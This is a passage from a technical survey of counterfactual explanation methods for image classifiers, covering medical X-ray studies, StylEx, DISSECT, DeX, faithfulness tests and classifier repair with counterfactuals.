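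To test whether these areas mattered to the classifier, the team took the pixels that were brightest in the difference map, replaced them with random values in the original picture, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The difference map did much better than a random ranking of pixels and about as well as saliency maps, which are heat maps usually computed from the classifier's gradient. Singla and colleagues repeated the test on X-rays in 2022, but filled in the deleted areas from their surroundings. The score fell faster with the difference map than with any of the gradient methods they tried. But they note that these tests have a weakness, because the picture stops looking like an X-ray as more pixels are deleted, and the classifier behaves inconsistently on such pictures.

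Even an accurate difference map shows only where the pictures differ, not what the difference is. If a heart grows by three pixels on each side, the map shows a thin bright ring around it, because the inside of the heart looks the same. A heart that shrinks by three pixels leaves a similar ring, because the map uses the absolute value of the difference. Keeping the sign would separate growth from shrinkage, but the classifier might still be responding to the heart's width, the sharpness of its outline or the amount of visible lung beside it. Two diseases that affect the same part of the chest may also produce similar maps.

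A map made from the first and last pictures in a series also does not show the order in which the changes happened. A change that was complete at a score of 0.3 looks the same as one that began at 0.8, long after the decision flipped. Subtracting the two pictures on either side of the decision boundary avoids this, although the differences between them may be faint.

### Measuring one feature along the series

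If a disease has a known visible sign, researchers can measure that sign in every picture. For cardiomegaly, the sign is heart size. The Pittsburgh team trained a network to outline the heart in X-rays, then carried each query's outline over to its generated versions by aligning the pictures. Average heart size rose with the requested score.

Singla and colleagues used measures closer to clinical practice. For cardiomegaly, they used the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates the condition. For pleural effusion, they looked at the costophrenic recess, the corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. The angle of this corner is normally sharp, but fluid makes it blunt. Measuring the angle requires an expert to mark three points, so they trained a detector to score how healthy the corner looked.

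They then compared each real X-ray with its own counterfactual in a paired t-test. This test uses the change within each pair, so that natural differences between patients don't hide the effect:

t = (average change) / (standard deviation of the changes / √n)

For 514 X-rays that the classifier had labeled positive for cardiomegaly, the ratio fell by 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Singla and colleagues report a t of 24.7, close to the value of about 26 that these rounded figures give. A t above about 2 is already unlikely to arise by chance. The table shows the averages for both conditions.

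| Measure | Real negatives | The same X-rays made positive | Real positives | The same X-rays made negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Healthy-recess score | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

All four changes go in the direction a doctor would expect. Their exact sizes are less certain, because some of the published statistics are inconsistent. For example, the average change of −0.19 for positive cases of pleural effusion lies outside its 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to −0.09.

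The sizes still suggest that heart width only partly explains the scores. The X-rays made positive had to score above 0.8, like the real positives, but their average ratio was 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the real positives. Something else must have helped raise their scores. The classifier may use other signs of heart disease, or the generator may have added something that the ratio doesn't capture.

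Singla and colleagues conclude that a classifier uses clinically relevant information if its decision and the clinical measure change together. This doesn't quite follow, because they changed the requested score and observed the heart. To show that the classifier uses heart size, they would need to change the heart and check whether the score changes. During training, the discriminator learns what real X-rays in each score range look like, and the high-scoring ones tend to have large hearts. The generator might therefore enlarge the heart even if the classifier responded only to something that often accompanies a large heart, such as fluid in the lungs.

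### A smile classifier with a planted confounder

A researcher can plant a known bias in a classifier and see whether the series reveals it. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* trained one smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male, and another on data balanced by gender. Gender was a confounder for the first classifier, meaning an attribute correlated with the label but not part of its definition. The paper generated counterfactuals for both classifiers from the same validation pictures and used a separate gender classifier to check whether the person's perceived gender had changed.

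| Training data | Counterfactuals made | Perceived as female | Perceived gender changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All smiling faces male | Smiling | 48% | 12% |
| All smiling faces male | Not smiling | 82% | 35% |
| Balanced | Smiling | 52% | 7% |
| Balanced | Not smiling | 53% | 8% |

The bias is clear when the series removes a smile. The paper's text describes faces changing gender as the smile grows, but in that direction the classifiers differ by only five percentage points, and the team gives no margin of error.

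The 7% and 8% for the balanced classifier serve as a baseline. They may come from mistakes by the gender classifier, or from changes the generator makes for reasons unrelated to the smile classifier. Without a baseline, the 12% would be hard to interpret, and someone auditing a classifier in use rarely has an unbiased version to compare it with.

A low percentage is also weak evidence that the classifier ignores gender. If widening the mouth is enough to reach the requested score, the generator can leave perceived gender unchanged even if changing it would also have raised the score. The percentage therefore measures how often the generator changed perceived gender, not how much weight the classifier gives it.

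The metric's main limitation is that someone must suspect a particular attribute and have a detector for it. If the smiling faces had all worn earrings, the gender classifier would not have revealed this. The team also tried a broader check with a classifier that recognised five attributes: youth, smiling, black hair, bangs and the absence of a beard. They made counterfactuals for one attribute and counted how often the other four flipped. This check needs no extra detector, but it can only find links among attributes that the classifier recognises.

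### StylEx: changing one coordinate at a time

A method that doesn't start from a suspected attribute has to find candidates. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by a team at Google, introduced StylEx, which looks for them inside the generator. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its latent code into a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, that control the generator's layers. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls one visible attribute, such as eye shape.

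An ordinary StyleGAN2 knows nothing about the classifier and may fail to reproduce the details it uses. StylEx therefore trains the generator together with an encoder and the fixed classifier, and penalises rebuilt pictures whose classification differs from the original's. A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter for a target class, such as "dog":

1. Take a set of pictures that the classifier puts in another class.
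2. Change each coordinate in each picture, once up and once down, and record how much the logit for "dog" changes.
3. Average these changes over the pictures. If a coordinate raises the average logit in both directions, ignore it, because its effect is inconsistent.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove every picture in which this change raised the logit by more than a set threshold, and return to step 3 with the remaining pictures.

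The search stops when it has found enough coordinates or has no pictures left. Removing pictures in step 5 keeps the search from repeatedly finding the same kind of evidence. The next table shows invented logit changes for three cat pictures.

| Picture | Larger pupils | Floppy ears | Open mouth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

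AttFind picks the pupils first. With a threshold of 1.5, it then removes pictures A and B. It picks the open mouth next because that feature has the largest effect on picture C. Ranking the features by average effect would have put the ears second, although they affect the same pictures as the pupils and have almost no effect on C.

To explain a single picture, StylEx can rank the coordinates by their separate effects on that picture. It can also change them one after another, each time choosing the one that moves the score most toward the other class given those already changed, until the predicted class changes. The second option is useful if no single attribute has much effect. In one example, three changes to a diseased leaf each moved the score only slightly, but together they made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

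The Google team then tested how often changing at most ten attributes could flip the decision, using 1,000 pictures for each classifier. The first two columns below use an ordinary StyleGAN2. The first uses an earlier method that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between pictures with different labels, and the second uses coordinates selected by AttFind.

| Classifier | Chosen by difference between labels | Chosen by AttFind | Full StylEx |
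| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

Changing the coordinates that differed most between men and women in the data flipped only 14.3% of the gender decisions, while changing coordinates chosen by their effect on the classifier flipped 82.7%. This is good evidence that a feature can differ between classes without strongly affecting the score.

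Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas. Without it, the generator produced only healthy-looking eyes, so no coordinate could show the disease. The figure for cats and dogs is low because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are too few. With 40 attributes, StylEx flipped 94% of the decisions.

The top attribute StylEx found for perceived age was glasses, and Ha and Bender's age estimator also responded to them. Wearing glasses doesn't make a person older. The Google team stresses that StylEx explains what the classifier has learned, and that a change in the classifier's output may reflect a bias in the training data.

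StylEx comes closer than a difference map to identifying the features that move the score, because AttFind changes a coordinate and measures the effect on the score. But one coordinate may alter two visible features at once. Someone also has to look at the pictures and name each attribute, and every new classifier needs its own generator.

The search can also be slow. A generator for 256 by 256 pixel pictures has 3,040 style coordinates. To change each one in two directions on 600 X-rays, AttFind has to generate and score more than 3.6 million pictures, which took 12 hours in tests by Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), reported in *CheXplaining in Style*. They replaced the separate coordinates with eight combined directions, found by principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many variables to a few. Their search, EigenFind, took five minutes and flipped nearly as many decisions: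 95% instead of 96% for cardiomegaly, 91% instead of 94% for pleural effusion, and 94% with either method for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung.

The faster search separates features less well. Radiologists listed the signs of each disease and then looked for them in ten healthy X-rays that EigenFind had altered along its three strongest directions. Each direction introduced at least two of the listed signs. A flip in the classifier's decision therefore shows that the direction as a whole affects the classifier, but not which sign is responsible.

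### DISSECT: learning several routes at once

StylEx searches for separate features after training its generator. DISSECT, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues built on progressive exaggeration, separates them during training. Its generator receives a requested score and a route number. With two routes, each query gets two series, and both should run from one class to the other.

So far, the two series could make the same change, so DISSECT adds another network, the disentangler. It takes a query and a changed picture and predicts which route produced the change. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the disentangler gives to the correct route. With two routes, giving each the same probability means p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while p = 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05. A second term applies the same loss to the change that takes the picture back to its original score. The generator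 also trains on this loss, which pushes it to make its routes look different.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on three classifiers whose deciding features or biases they had built in. One classifier accepted images with a red object or a cyan floor. DISSECT found both features, but progressive exaggeration did not, even when modified to produce two series.

The second classifier separated harmless from cancerous spots in artificial pictures of skin. The cancerous spots more often had surgical markings next to them, as in some collections of real pictures. DISSECT found separate series of changes for asymmetrical shapes, jagged borders and uneven colours, and another that added surgical markings.

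The third was a smile classifier trained on smiling faces that all had blond hair or bangs, and on unsmiling faces that had neither. One of DISSECT's routes mainly turned the hair blond and the other added bangs.

The researchers measured how distinct the routes were by training a new network to recognise the route from the pictures. Recall in the table is the share of cases in which this network identified the correct route.

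| Dataset | Accuracy, modified progressive exaggeration | Accuracy, DISSECT | Recall, modified progressive exaggeration | Recall, DISSECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured shapes | 45.3% | 100% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Skin pictures | 85.1% | 96.0% | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| Faces | 18.7% | 95.0% | 15.2% | 96.1% |

The 85.1% accuracy for the skin pictures is misleading. The network detected the correct route in only 0.7% of cases, so its accuracy must come almost entirely from predicting "no" for each route. Recall is a better measure, and by that measure DISSECT has a large advantage on all three datasets.

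Routes that look different may still change the score through the same feature. The disentangler only has to tell the routes apart, so two series could in principle make the same decisive change and differ only in irrelevant ones. DISSECT may also miss weak influences, because every route has to cover the whole range of scores. A feature that can raise the score by only 0.1 can't do that alone, so the generator has to combine it with a stronger one. StylEx can show such a feature and its small effect separately. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also warn that DISSECT isn't guaranteed to find every bias or to produce only routes that are meaningful to people.

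### Attaching names to the changes

With StylEx and DISSECT, a person has to describe what each attribute or route does. Goldwasser and Hooker automated this step for their latent search, Counterfactual Attacks, using datasets whose pictures already have labels such as "lipstick" or "bushy eyebrows". They train one predictor for each attribute, and then score attribute a by

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range

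where x is the query, x′ its counterfactual and gₐ the attribute's predictor. For yes-or-no attributes the range is 1. If the lipstick predictor gives 0.9 for the query and 0.2 for the counterfactual, lipstick gets a score of −0.7.

Training dozens of neural networks would take a lot of computation, so the researchers fitted simple logistic regressions to the latent codes of 10,000 faces. To summarise a classifier, they averaged the regression scores over 100 counterfactuals, reversing the sign whenever the search had lowered the classifier's output. Otherwise, a feature that appears as the output moves one way and disappears as it moves the other would cancel out. For classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender, the features with the highest averages included makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

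Goldwasser and Hooker call these scores feature attributions, but φ measures how much an attribute changed, and its formula doesn't include the classifier under study. If a search for a younger face happens to add lipstick, lipstick gets a high score whether or not the classifier responds to it. The scores can also miss an obvious change. In one example, the search removed a person's hair below the ears to change the predicted gender, but the dataset has no label for hair length. The nearest label was "wavy hair", which is probably part of why it ranked high for gender.

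The same predictors could be run on every picture in a series, not just the last. This would rule out some candidates with little extra work, because an attribute that changes only after the series crosses the decision boundary can't have caused the flip.

Oueslati and colleagues use a diffusion model with a concept bottleneck, a layer that must represent a picture through named concepts before the model classifies it. The guidance works on these concepts instead of pixels, and a mask limits the edit to the relevant regions. The changes are therefore named, but the classifier that guides them is built into the diffusion model.

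Some recent methods take the names from a language model. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe DeX, which explains why a classifier considers a photograph too private to share. DeX needs no training and never edits the photograph. It works on the picture's embedding, a list of numbers in a space that pictures and text share:

1. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to a few tags.
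2. DeX forms every combination of one, two or three tags. Seven tags give 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 combinations.
3. For each combination, DeX takes the embedding of a phrase with the tags, subtracts the embedding of a neutral phrase such as "a photo of object", and scales the result to length 1.
4. DeX subtracts this direction from the picture's embedding and checks whether the classifier now answers "public".
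5. From the combinations that flip the decision, DeX selects up to three that are different from one another and offer a good trade-off between a confident flip and a small change.

DeX found at least one flip for 99.43% of the correctly classified private pictures in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% in VISPR. For comparison, Baia and Cavallaro added random noise to the embeddings. At least one of 200 random changes flipped the decision for 22% of the pictures in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. When they counted only flips with a confidence of at least 0.7, these shares fell to 3% and 26%, while DeX's stayed high. The names are therefore more trustworthy for PrivacyAlert, because random noise confidently flipped far fewer of its pictures.

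The changes aren't small either, since the average cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings was about 0.64 (an angle of roughly 50°). Because the privacy classifier in these tests is linear, subtracting the direction for "woman" changes the logit by the same amount in every picture. Pictures differ only in which tags they get and how far they are from the boundary.

A missing tag can lead to a wrong explanation. In one case the description mentioned six people around a table, but the language model extracted only "dining table", "chairs", "cups", "bottle", "backpacks", "conversation" and "studies". None of the 63 tag combinations therefore included the people, although Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people alone is enough to make a picture private in this data.

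Vision-language models can also explain their own answers, and *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes a way to test these explanations. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. A language model then extracts the visual feature that the explanation presents as the main cause, and writes an instruction for an image editor to change only that feature. If the vision-language model gives the same answer for the edited picture, the feature probably mattered less than the explanation suggested.

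*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) extends this to chains in which each edit builds on the last. Such a chain resembles a counterfactual series in which every step has a name. However, a language model judges the answer against the final picture, and the answer doesn't have to change at each step. This tests the explanation as a whole, so to find out which edit mattered, someone would have to ask the question again after every edit.

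### Testing whether a feature drives the score

To separate a feature that moves the score from those that only change along with it, a researcher has to change one feature while leaving the others alone. They can add only the suspected feature to the query and see how far the score rises. They can also start from the end of the series, restore only that feature to its original state, and see how far the score falls.

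For the toy classifier with the logit 2a + b − 4, the series ran from (1, 0) to (2.6, 0.8), and the logit rose by 4. Suppose a third feature, c, also went from 0 to 1, but the classifier doesn't use it. Changing only a in the query to its final value raises the logit by 3.2, changing only b raises it by 0.8, and changing only c does nothing. Restoring the features one at a time at the end of the series lowers the logit by the same amounts.

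The two tests agree here because the features contribute independently. They can disagree if features interact, as in the classifier that accepted either a red object or a cyan floor. If a series ends with both, the classifier still accepts the picture after either colour alone is restored. A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. The table shows the result of each test for a feature A when a series changes both A and B.

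| What the classifier requires | Adding only A to the query | Restoring only A at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Flips | Flips |
| A or B | Flips | No flip |
| A and B | No flip | Flips |
| B | No flip | No flip |

Only the last row justifies concluding that A played no part, and only for this query and the range over which A changed.

If A has no effect, it may be a companion of the driver or a side effect of the generator, and real data can help distinguish the two. If A and B usually occur together in real pictures, the generator probably learned to change them together. If they don't, and A also changes when the generator merely reconstructs the query, A is more likely to be a side effect. The distinction matters because a companion will probably appear in most series for that classifier and may look like a consistent finding.

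Changing one feature alone is often difficult. Painting over an object can leave a patch that the classifier responds to, so a careful tester also paints over an area of the same size elsewhere. Some features rarely occur separately. A broad smile with completely flat cheeks would look strange, and the classifier's response to such a face may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary ones. It may then be better to look for real pictures in which one feature appears without the other, even if there are few.

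In one example from Atad and colleagues, a pacemaker appeared in a healthy X-ray when they moved it toward cardiomegaly. They took this as a sign that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease, but the pacemaker may only have accompanied other changes along the same direction. Singla and colleagues tested the effect of pacemakers more directly by painting over them, which changed the score by only 0.03 on average. They concluded that pacemakers didn't influence their classifier, but it was a different classifier from the one Atad and colleagues used and was trained on different data.

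Their result is stronger evidence than a pacemaker that appears in a series, but it has two gaps, both because all the X-rays they used were already positive. First, probabilities change very little near 1. A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 lowers the logit by 0.95, about eight times as much as a fall from 0.53 to 0.50, so the change in logits would have been more informative. Second, if an enlarged heart was enough by itself for a positive result, removing the pacemaker would barely change the score, as in the "A or B" row of the table. Adding a pacemaker to X-rays with normal hearts and measuring how far the logit rises would complete the test.

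## Whether the series reflects the classifier or the generator

A visible change in a series may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, but it may also come from what the generator learned about typical images or from the search that produced the picture. If a pacemaker appears halfway through, for example, the generator drew it, and the classifier supplied only the scores and, in most methods, the gradients. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues make this their main objection to generative methods, which "explain one black-box model using another" (*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, 2026).

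The scores aren't in doubt if they come from running the finished pictures through the classifier. But a series may mislead a reader about which edit changed the score, and it may leave out other features the classifier uses.

### How a generator can distort a series

A series can only contain features that the generator can draw. For the toy classifier with the logit 2a + b − 4, a generator that could change only b would take the query from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The series would reach the boundary and all its scores would be correct, but a, which has twice the weight of b, would never change.

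Latent Shift probably has this problem, since its autoencoder lowers classifiers' scores even without a shift, and lowers some more than others. On X-rays labelled with cardiomegaly, Cohen and colleagues found that reconstruction lowered one classifier's average score from 0.60 to 0.57 and another's from 0.70 to 0.50. The second classifier apparently relied on some detail that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so a series from that autoencoder is unlikely to show it.

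Generators also tend to change correlated features together, such as the mouth and cheeks of a smiling face. In CelebA, the label "blond hair" is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a method that moves a face's code straight toward the boundary of a "blond" classifier can change hair colour, makeup and gender all at once. The classifier may use all three or only the hair. In 2025, Bender and colleagues obtained two separate counterfactuals for a classifier of this kind, one that changed the hair colour and another that changed features associated with gender. Two separate counterfactuals are better evidence that the classifier uses both than one face in which everything changed.

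A realistic picture can also hide an adversarial change. The 2025 paper tested DiME on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases. DiME flipped 93% of the classifier's decisions, but only 45% of those flips carried over to a retrained copy of the classifier, so many of the flips were probably adversarial. Because the diffusion model also redraws visible details, a viewer may attribute the flip to whichever visible change stands out.

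Finally, a picture can look convincingly like the other class while the classifier's prediction stays the same. CycleGAN trains one generator to turn healthy X-rays into diseased ones and another to do the reverse, without using the classifier. Singla and colleagues compared it with their own explainer. The table gives their explainer's FID as a multiple of CycleGAN's, so a value above 1 means CycleGAN's pictures were more realistic.

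| Measure | Enlarged heart | Fluid around lungs | Fluid in lungs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions flipped, classifier-guided | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| Decisions flipped, CycleGAN | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Relative FID, healthy to diseased | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Relative FID, diseased to healthy | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

CycleGAN's pictures were more realistic in every comparison, but it flipped only about half of the classifier's decisions. This figure probably understates how often the predicted class changed, because a change counted as a flip only if the score moved by more than 0.8, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.2 would count as a failure.

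If a generated X-ray convincingly shows an enlarged heart but the classifier gives it a low score, the classifier may have a blind spot, or the image may lack some detail that accompanies enlarged hearts in real X-rays. Either way, the image can't show what would change the classifier's output.

### Tests of faithfulness

The flip rate is the simplest test, and it is enough to reveal CycleGAN's problem. But it cannot detect adversarial changes, because they can flip nearly every decision.

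Checking whether the classifier's scores match the requested ones is a stricter test, but it has the same weakness. Suppose a generator widens the mouth a little more for each higher requested score, and also adds an invisible pattern just strong enough to make the classifier give that score. The scores would match perfectly even if the classifier ignored mouths.

Another approach is to change the classifier and check whether the explanation changes too. Cohen and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random values, one layer after another, starting from the output. After each step they recomputed the difference map from the Latent Shift series and measured how well its ranking of pixels matched the original ranking. Over 40 X-rays, the match fell faster for Latent Shift than for the gradient heat maps they tried. One of these, guided backpropagation, produced a very similar map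 even after they had randomized much of the network, which suggests that the map mostly reflected the X-ray.

This test is weak. A series made of adversarial changes would pass it easily, because those changes depend heavily on the classifier's weights. The test also checks only where the pictures differ, because a difference map shows nothing else. CycleGAN would fail, since its pictures don't depend on the classifier. Progressive exaggeration is harder to test because its generator uses the classifier only during training. Testing it would mean retraining the generator for each randomised version of the classifier.

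Planted confounders, as in the biased smile experiment, provide another test. The 2025 paper used simple pictures of a small square on a plain background. The task was to judge the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it in the training data, and the classifier learned to rely on the background. DiME flipped 32% of the decisions but scored zero on a measure of how often the background changed, so its flips must have come from something else. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer flipped every decision and did change the background.

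Planted confounders are often easy to draw and see, so success with them is weak evidence about subtler ones. The test can also mislead if the generator learns from the same biased pictures as the classifier, because the generator will then tend to change the confounder whenever it changes the class, even if the classifier doesn't use the confounder. A fair control compares a biased classifier with an unbiased one while keeping the generator's training data the same.

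Checking whether a change also works on a second classifier is the most direct of these tests for adversarial changes. Bender and colleagues (2026) call measures of this kind "necessary but not sufficient", because a meaningless edit can score well if it happens to work on both models. The test can also reject a faithful counterfactual. A picture that exploits a quirk of the original classifier shows something true about that classifier, but it may fail the test if the second classifier lacks the quirk.

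### True and false counterfactuals

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) divides counterfactuals into true and false ones. A counterfactual is true if the real class changes along with the classifier's prediction, and false if only the prediction changes. In one example, a watermark in the corner of an image of an unsmiling face becomes more opaque, the mouth stays closed, and the prediction changes to "smiling". This counterfactual is false because the person still isn't smiling, but it may be faithful to a classifier that has learned to use the watermark.

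A false counterfactual is also harder to blame on the generator. In one version of the data, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark, and the generator learned from the same pictures. If both the mouth and the watermark change, the generator may be repeating this correlation. If the watermark changes but the mouth doesn't, the correlation can't be the explanation, although an adversarial change still could be.

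Delzer and Bender used false counterfactuals to repair classifiers, with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. Generate counterfactuals for the biased classifier, four for each picture in this study.
2. Ask a teacher, who would normally be a human expert, for the real class of each one.
3. Add the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original label, and discard the true ones.
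4. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

An unsmiling face with a bold watermark therefore enters the training data labelled "not smiling". Such faces were rare before, so the classifier could rely on the watermark and still make few errors. A true counterfactual would usually add another example of a combination that is already common.

The study compared this method with four others on nine versions of five datasets. Eight versions had only 800 training pictures, and each rare combination of class and confounder appeared in eight pictures. In the rows marked "both", the confounder was associated with the label in both classes. In those marked "one", it was strongly skewed in one class and evenly split in the other. The table shows accuracy on new pictures, averaged over the four combinations of class and confounder.

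| Task and confounder | Before repair | Best other method | With counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square and background, both | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Square and background, one | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smile and watermark, both | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smile and watermark, one | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair and gender, both | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair and gender, one | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
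| Cancer and hospital, both | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer and hospital, one | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage and size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Counterfactuals gave the best result in six of the nine cases. In seven cases the best alternative was RR-ClArC, which penalises a classifier's sensitivity to the confounder, and in the other two it was a method that retrains the last layer on a balanced set of pictures. Some of the differences are small. The lead on follicles, for instance, was measured on about 150 test pictures.

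On the cancer images with the confounder skewed in one class, average accuracy didn't improve, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42% to 36%. The same method gained 23 percentage points on the other version of these images, so someone who tested it only there would not have expected it to fail.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The other methods used the confounder label for each picture, which is rarely available in practice. The counterfactual method didn't need those labels, but its teacher was a second classifier trained on balanced data, which could correctly classify combinations that were rare in the first classifier's training data. Bender also helped develop both the repair method and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which generated the counterfactuals, so the study isn't fully independent.

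Repairing a classifier by retraining it on counterfactuals can also test whether they are faithful to it. On the faces with a copyright tag in the 2025 paper, DiME and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer had similar flip rates. Retraining on DiME's counterfactuals removed 3% of the classifier's errors on data without the planted correlation, while retraining on the Explorer's removed 70%. If a counterfactual depends on an invisible quirk, adding it to the training data may remove the quirk but does little to reduce the classifier's reliance on the copyright tag. The 2026 paper therefore gives more weight to the improvement after retraining than to any measure of the pictures themselves. However, the test needs a teacher and balanced test data, and it only measures shortcuts that the test data can expose.

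### Keeping the generator close to the classifier

One reply to the objection is to train the generator together with the classifier. This strongly affects whether the classifier's output changes with the image. Without the KL loss, Singla and colleagues' explainer flipped no more decisions on enlarged hearts than CycleGAN did. Joint training can also help a generator draw the features the classifier uses, as StylEx showed for diseased retinas. But it rewards any change that produces the requested score, so it may encourage adversarial changes, and it doesn't stop correlated features from changing together.

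A second reply is to change the classifier's own features, where the boundary is known, and then turn the result into a picture. Mirror-CFE does this with the input to the last layer. *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) changes the responses of the filters in the last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. It predicts the smallest set of filters that would keep the current class. It also predicts which filters would have to respond more strongly to produce another class, and by how much. A decoder then turns the altered responses into a picture.

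The change in the filters is faithful almost by definition, since the rest of the classifier computes its answer from those filters. But people see the decoder's picture, and the decoder has its own limits and biases. Mirror-CFE's generator at first learned to encode the change as noise that people can't see. With both methods, someone still has to run the finished picture through the classifier to check it.

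The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues adds another check. Its method, DiDAE, uses a foundation model, a large pretrained network, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. A dictionary of directions in the space of these lists separates concepts from one another as far as possible. DiDAE moves a picture along one direction, as far as the highest or lowest value found in a set of real pictures, and a diffusion decoder draws the result. A flip counts only if the real classifier changes its answer for the finished picture and re-encoding that picture confirms that the concept changed in the intended direction.

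Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The directions with verified flips included graffiti and rail tracks. The pictures showed that the second direction, automatically named "tracks", represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture. One round of retraining to remove this shortcut raised the average accuracy over the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors.

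This is good evidence that the direction affected the classifier. But the second check covers only the intended concept, so the decoder could also have changed another concept that usually accompanies receding tracks.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by using no generator. Their method, published in September 2026, starts with real images that the classifier has labelled as diseased and finds which pixels in each were necessary for that label.

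A program called ReX divides an image into four parts, covers different combinations of them, usually with black, and records which combinations keep the diagnosis. It divides the important parts further and repeats the process from different starting divisions to rank every pixel. It then uses the ranking to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis by itself. In the version that worked best, removing these pixels must also change the diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues call this set a causal explanation.

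For a query that the classifier calls healthy, the method then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased image closest to the query and look up its causal explanation.
2. List the different pixel values in that explanation, in order.
3. Place a small rectangle on the query, at the centre of the explanation or wherever a doctor chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a little toward the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
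5. If the answer is still "healthy", move the pixels further. If the picture gets too far from the query, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. When the answer changes, smooth the edges of the patch.

The method returns only the last picture, but saving and scoring all the pictures from steps 4 and 5 would give a counterfactual series. Once the explanations are stored, the same query always gives the same result. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

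Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. They counted a counterfactual as a success only if it flipped the decision and stayed within a set distance of the query. They measured distance with LPIPS, which roughly matches human judgements of similarity. The method succeeded for 85% of brain scans within a distance of 0.25, and for 67% of skin pictures within 0.48. At these distances it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. With a looser limit on the skin pictures, both generators succeeded more often, but by changing far more of the picture.

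The GAN's results illustrate the objection. It flipped most decisions on the brain scans, but every picture it produced was further from its query, in plain pixel distance, than 99% of pairs of scans are from each other. Its counterfactuals also resembled each other much more than the original scans did. It seems to have learned one transformation that works for nearly everyone, which reveals little about any particular patient. However, Kelly and colleagues trained both generators with default settings, so a better-tuned GAN might have avoided this.

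The method gives up clinical plausibility, since its patches don't have to look like tumours. Kelly and colleagues argue that an auditor shouldn't require plausibility, because they want to expose cases where a small change with no medical meaning makes the classifier predict disease. The method also depends on a varied collection of diseased images, and it only turns healthy results into diseased ones. Small patches are poorly suited to signs that involve the whole picture, such as the overall shape of an organ.

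The method is also only partly tied to the classifier's own evidence, because it copies the pixel values from an explanation but not their arrangement. If the explanation contains the values 120, 180 and 200, a pixel with a value of 100 moves toward 120, wherever the 120 was in the original tumour. The classifier's decision may have depended on those values forming a particular shape, and it may respond to the new patch for another reason. ReX also depends on how the classifier responds to partly blacked-out images, which are unrealistic.

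The patch could even be adversarial. Kelly and colleagues measured success and distance, and an adversarial patch would do well on both. Testing the patches on a separately trained copy of the classifier would show how many depend on quirks of the original's weights. Working without a generator removes one source of confusion, but it doesn't explain why the classification flips.

### When the classifier relies on unnatural patterns

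"Plausible" can mean that a picture looks real or that the change in it makes medical sense. A tissue image with another hospital's colour cast looks real, but no disease alters the cast. If a classifier relies on the cast, a faithful series has to change it, even if a pathologist finds the change absurd. Such a series can still look real, and an auditor has little reason to insist that the change make medical sense.

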